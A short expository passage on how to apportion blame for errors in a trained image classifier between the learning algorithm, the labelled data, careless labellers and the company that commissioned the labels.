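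Sometimes either a different learner or a few hundred more photographs would have prevented the error. In those cases, there is no fact about whether the learner or the data was the real cause, just as there is no single correct way to split a prediction by percentage between labels and learner. Blame depends on other things, such as who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it at reasonable cost. Labellers often don't know how a company will use their answers, and they seldom choose the questions or the time allowed. A labeller who clicks at random to finish sooner is at fault for the wrong labels. But only the company could have paid for a second opinion on a small sample, which would have exposed the problem.
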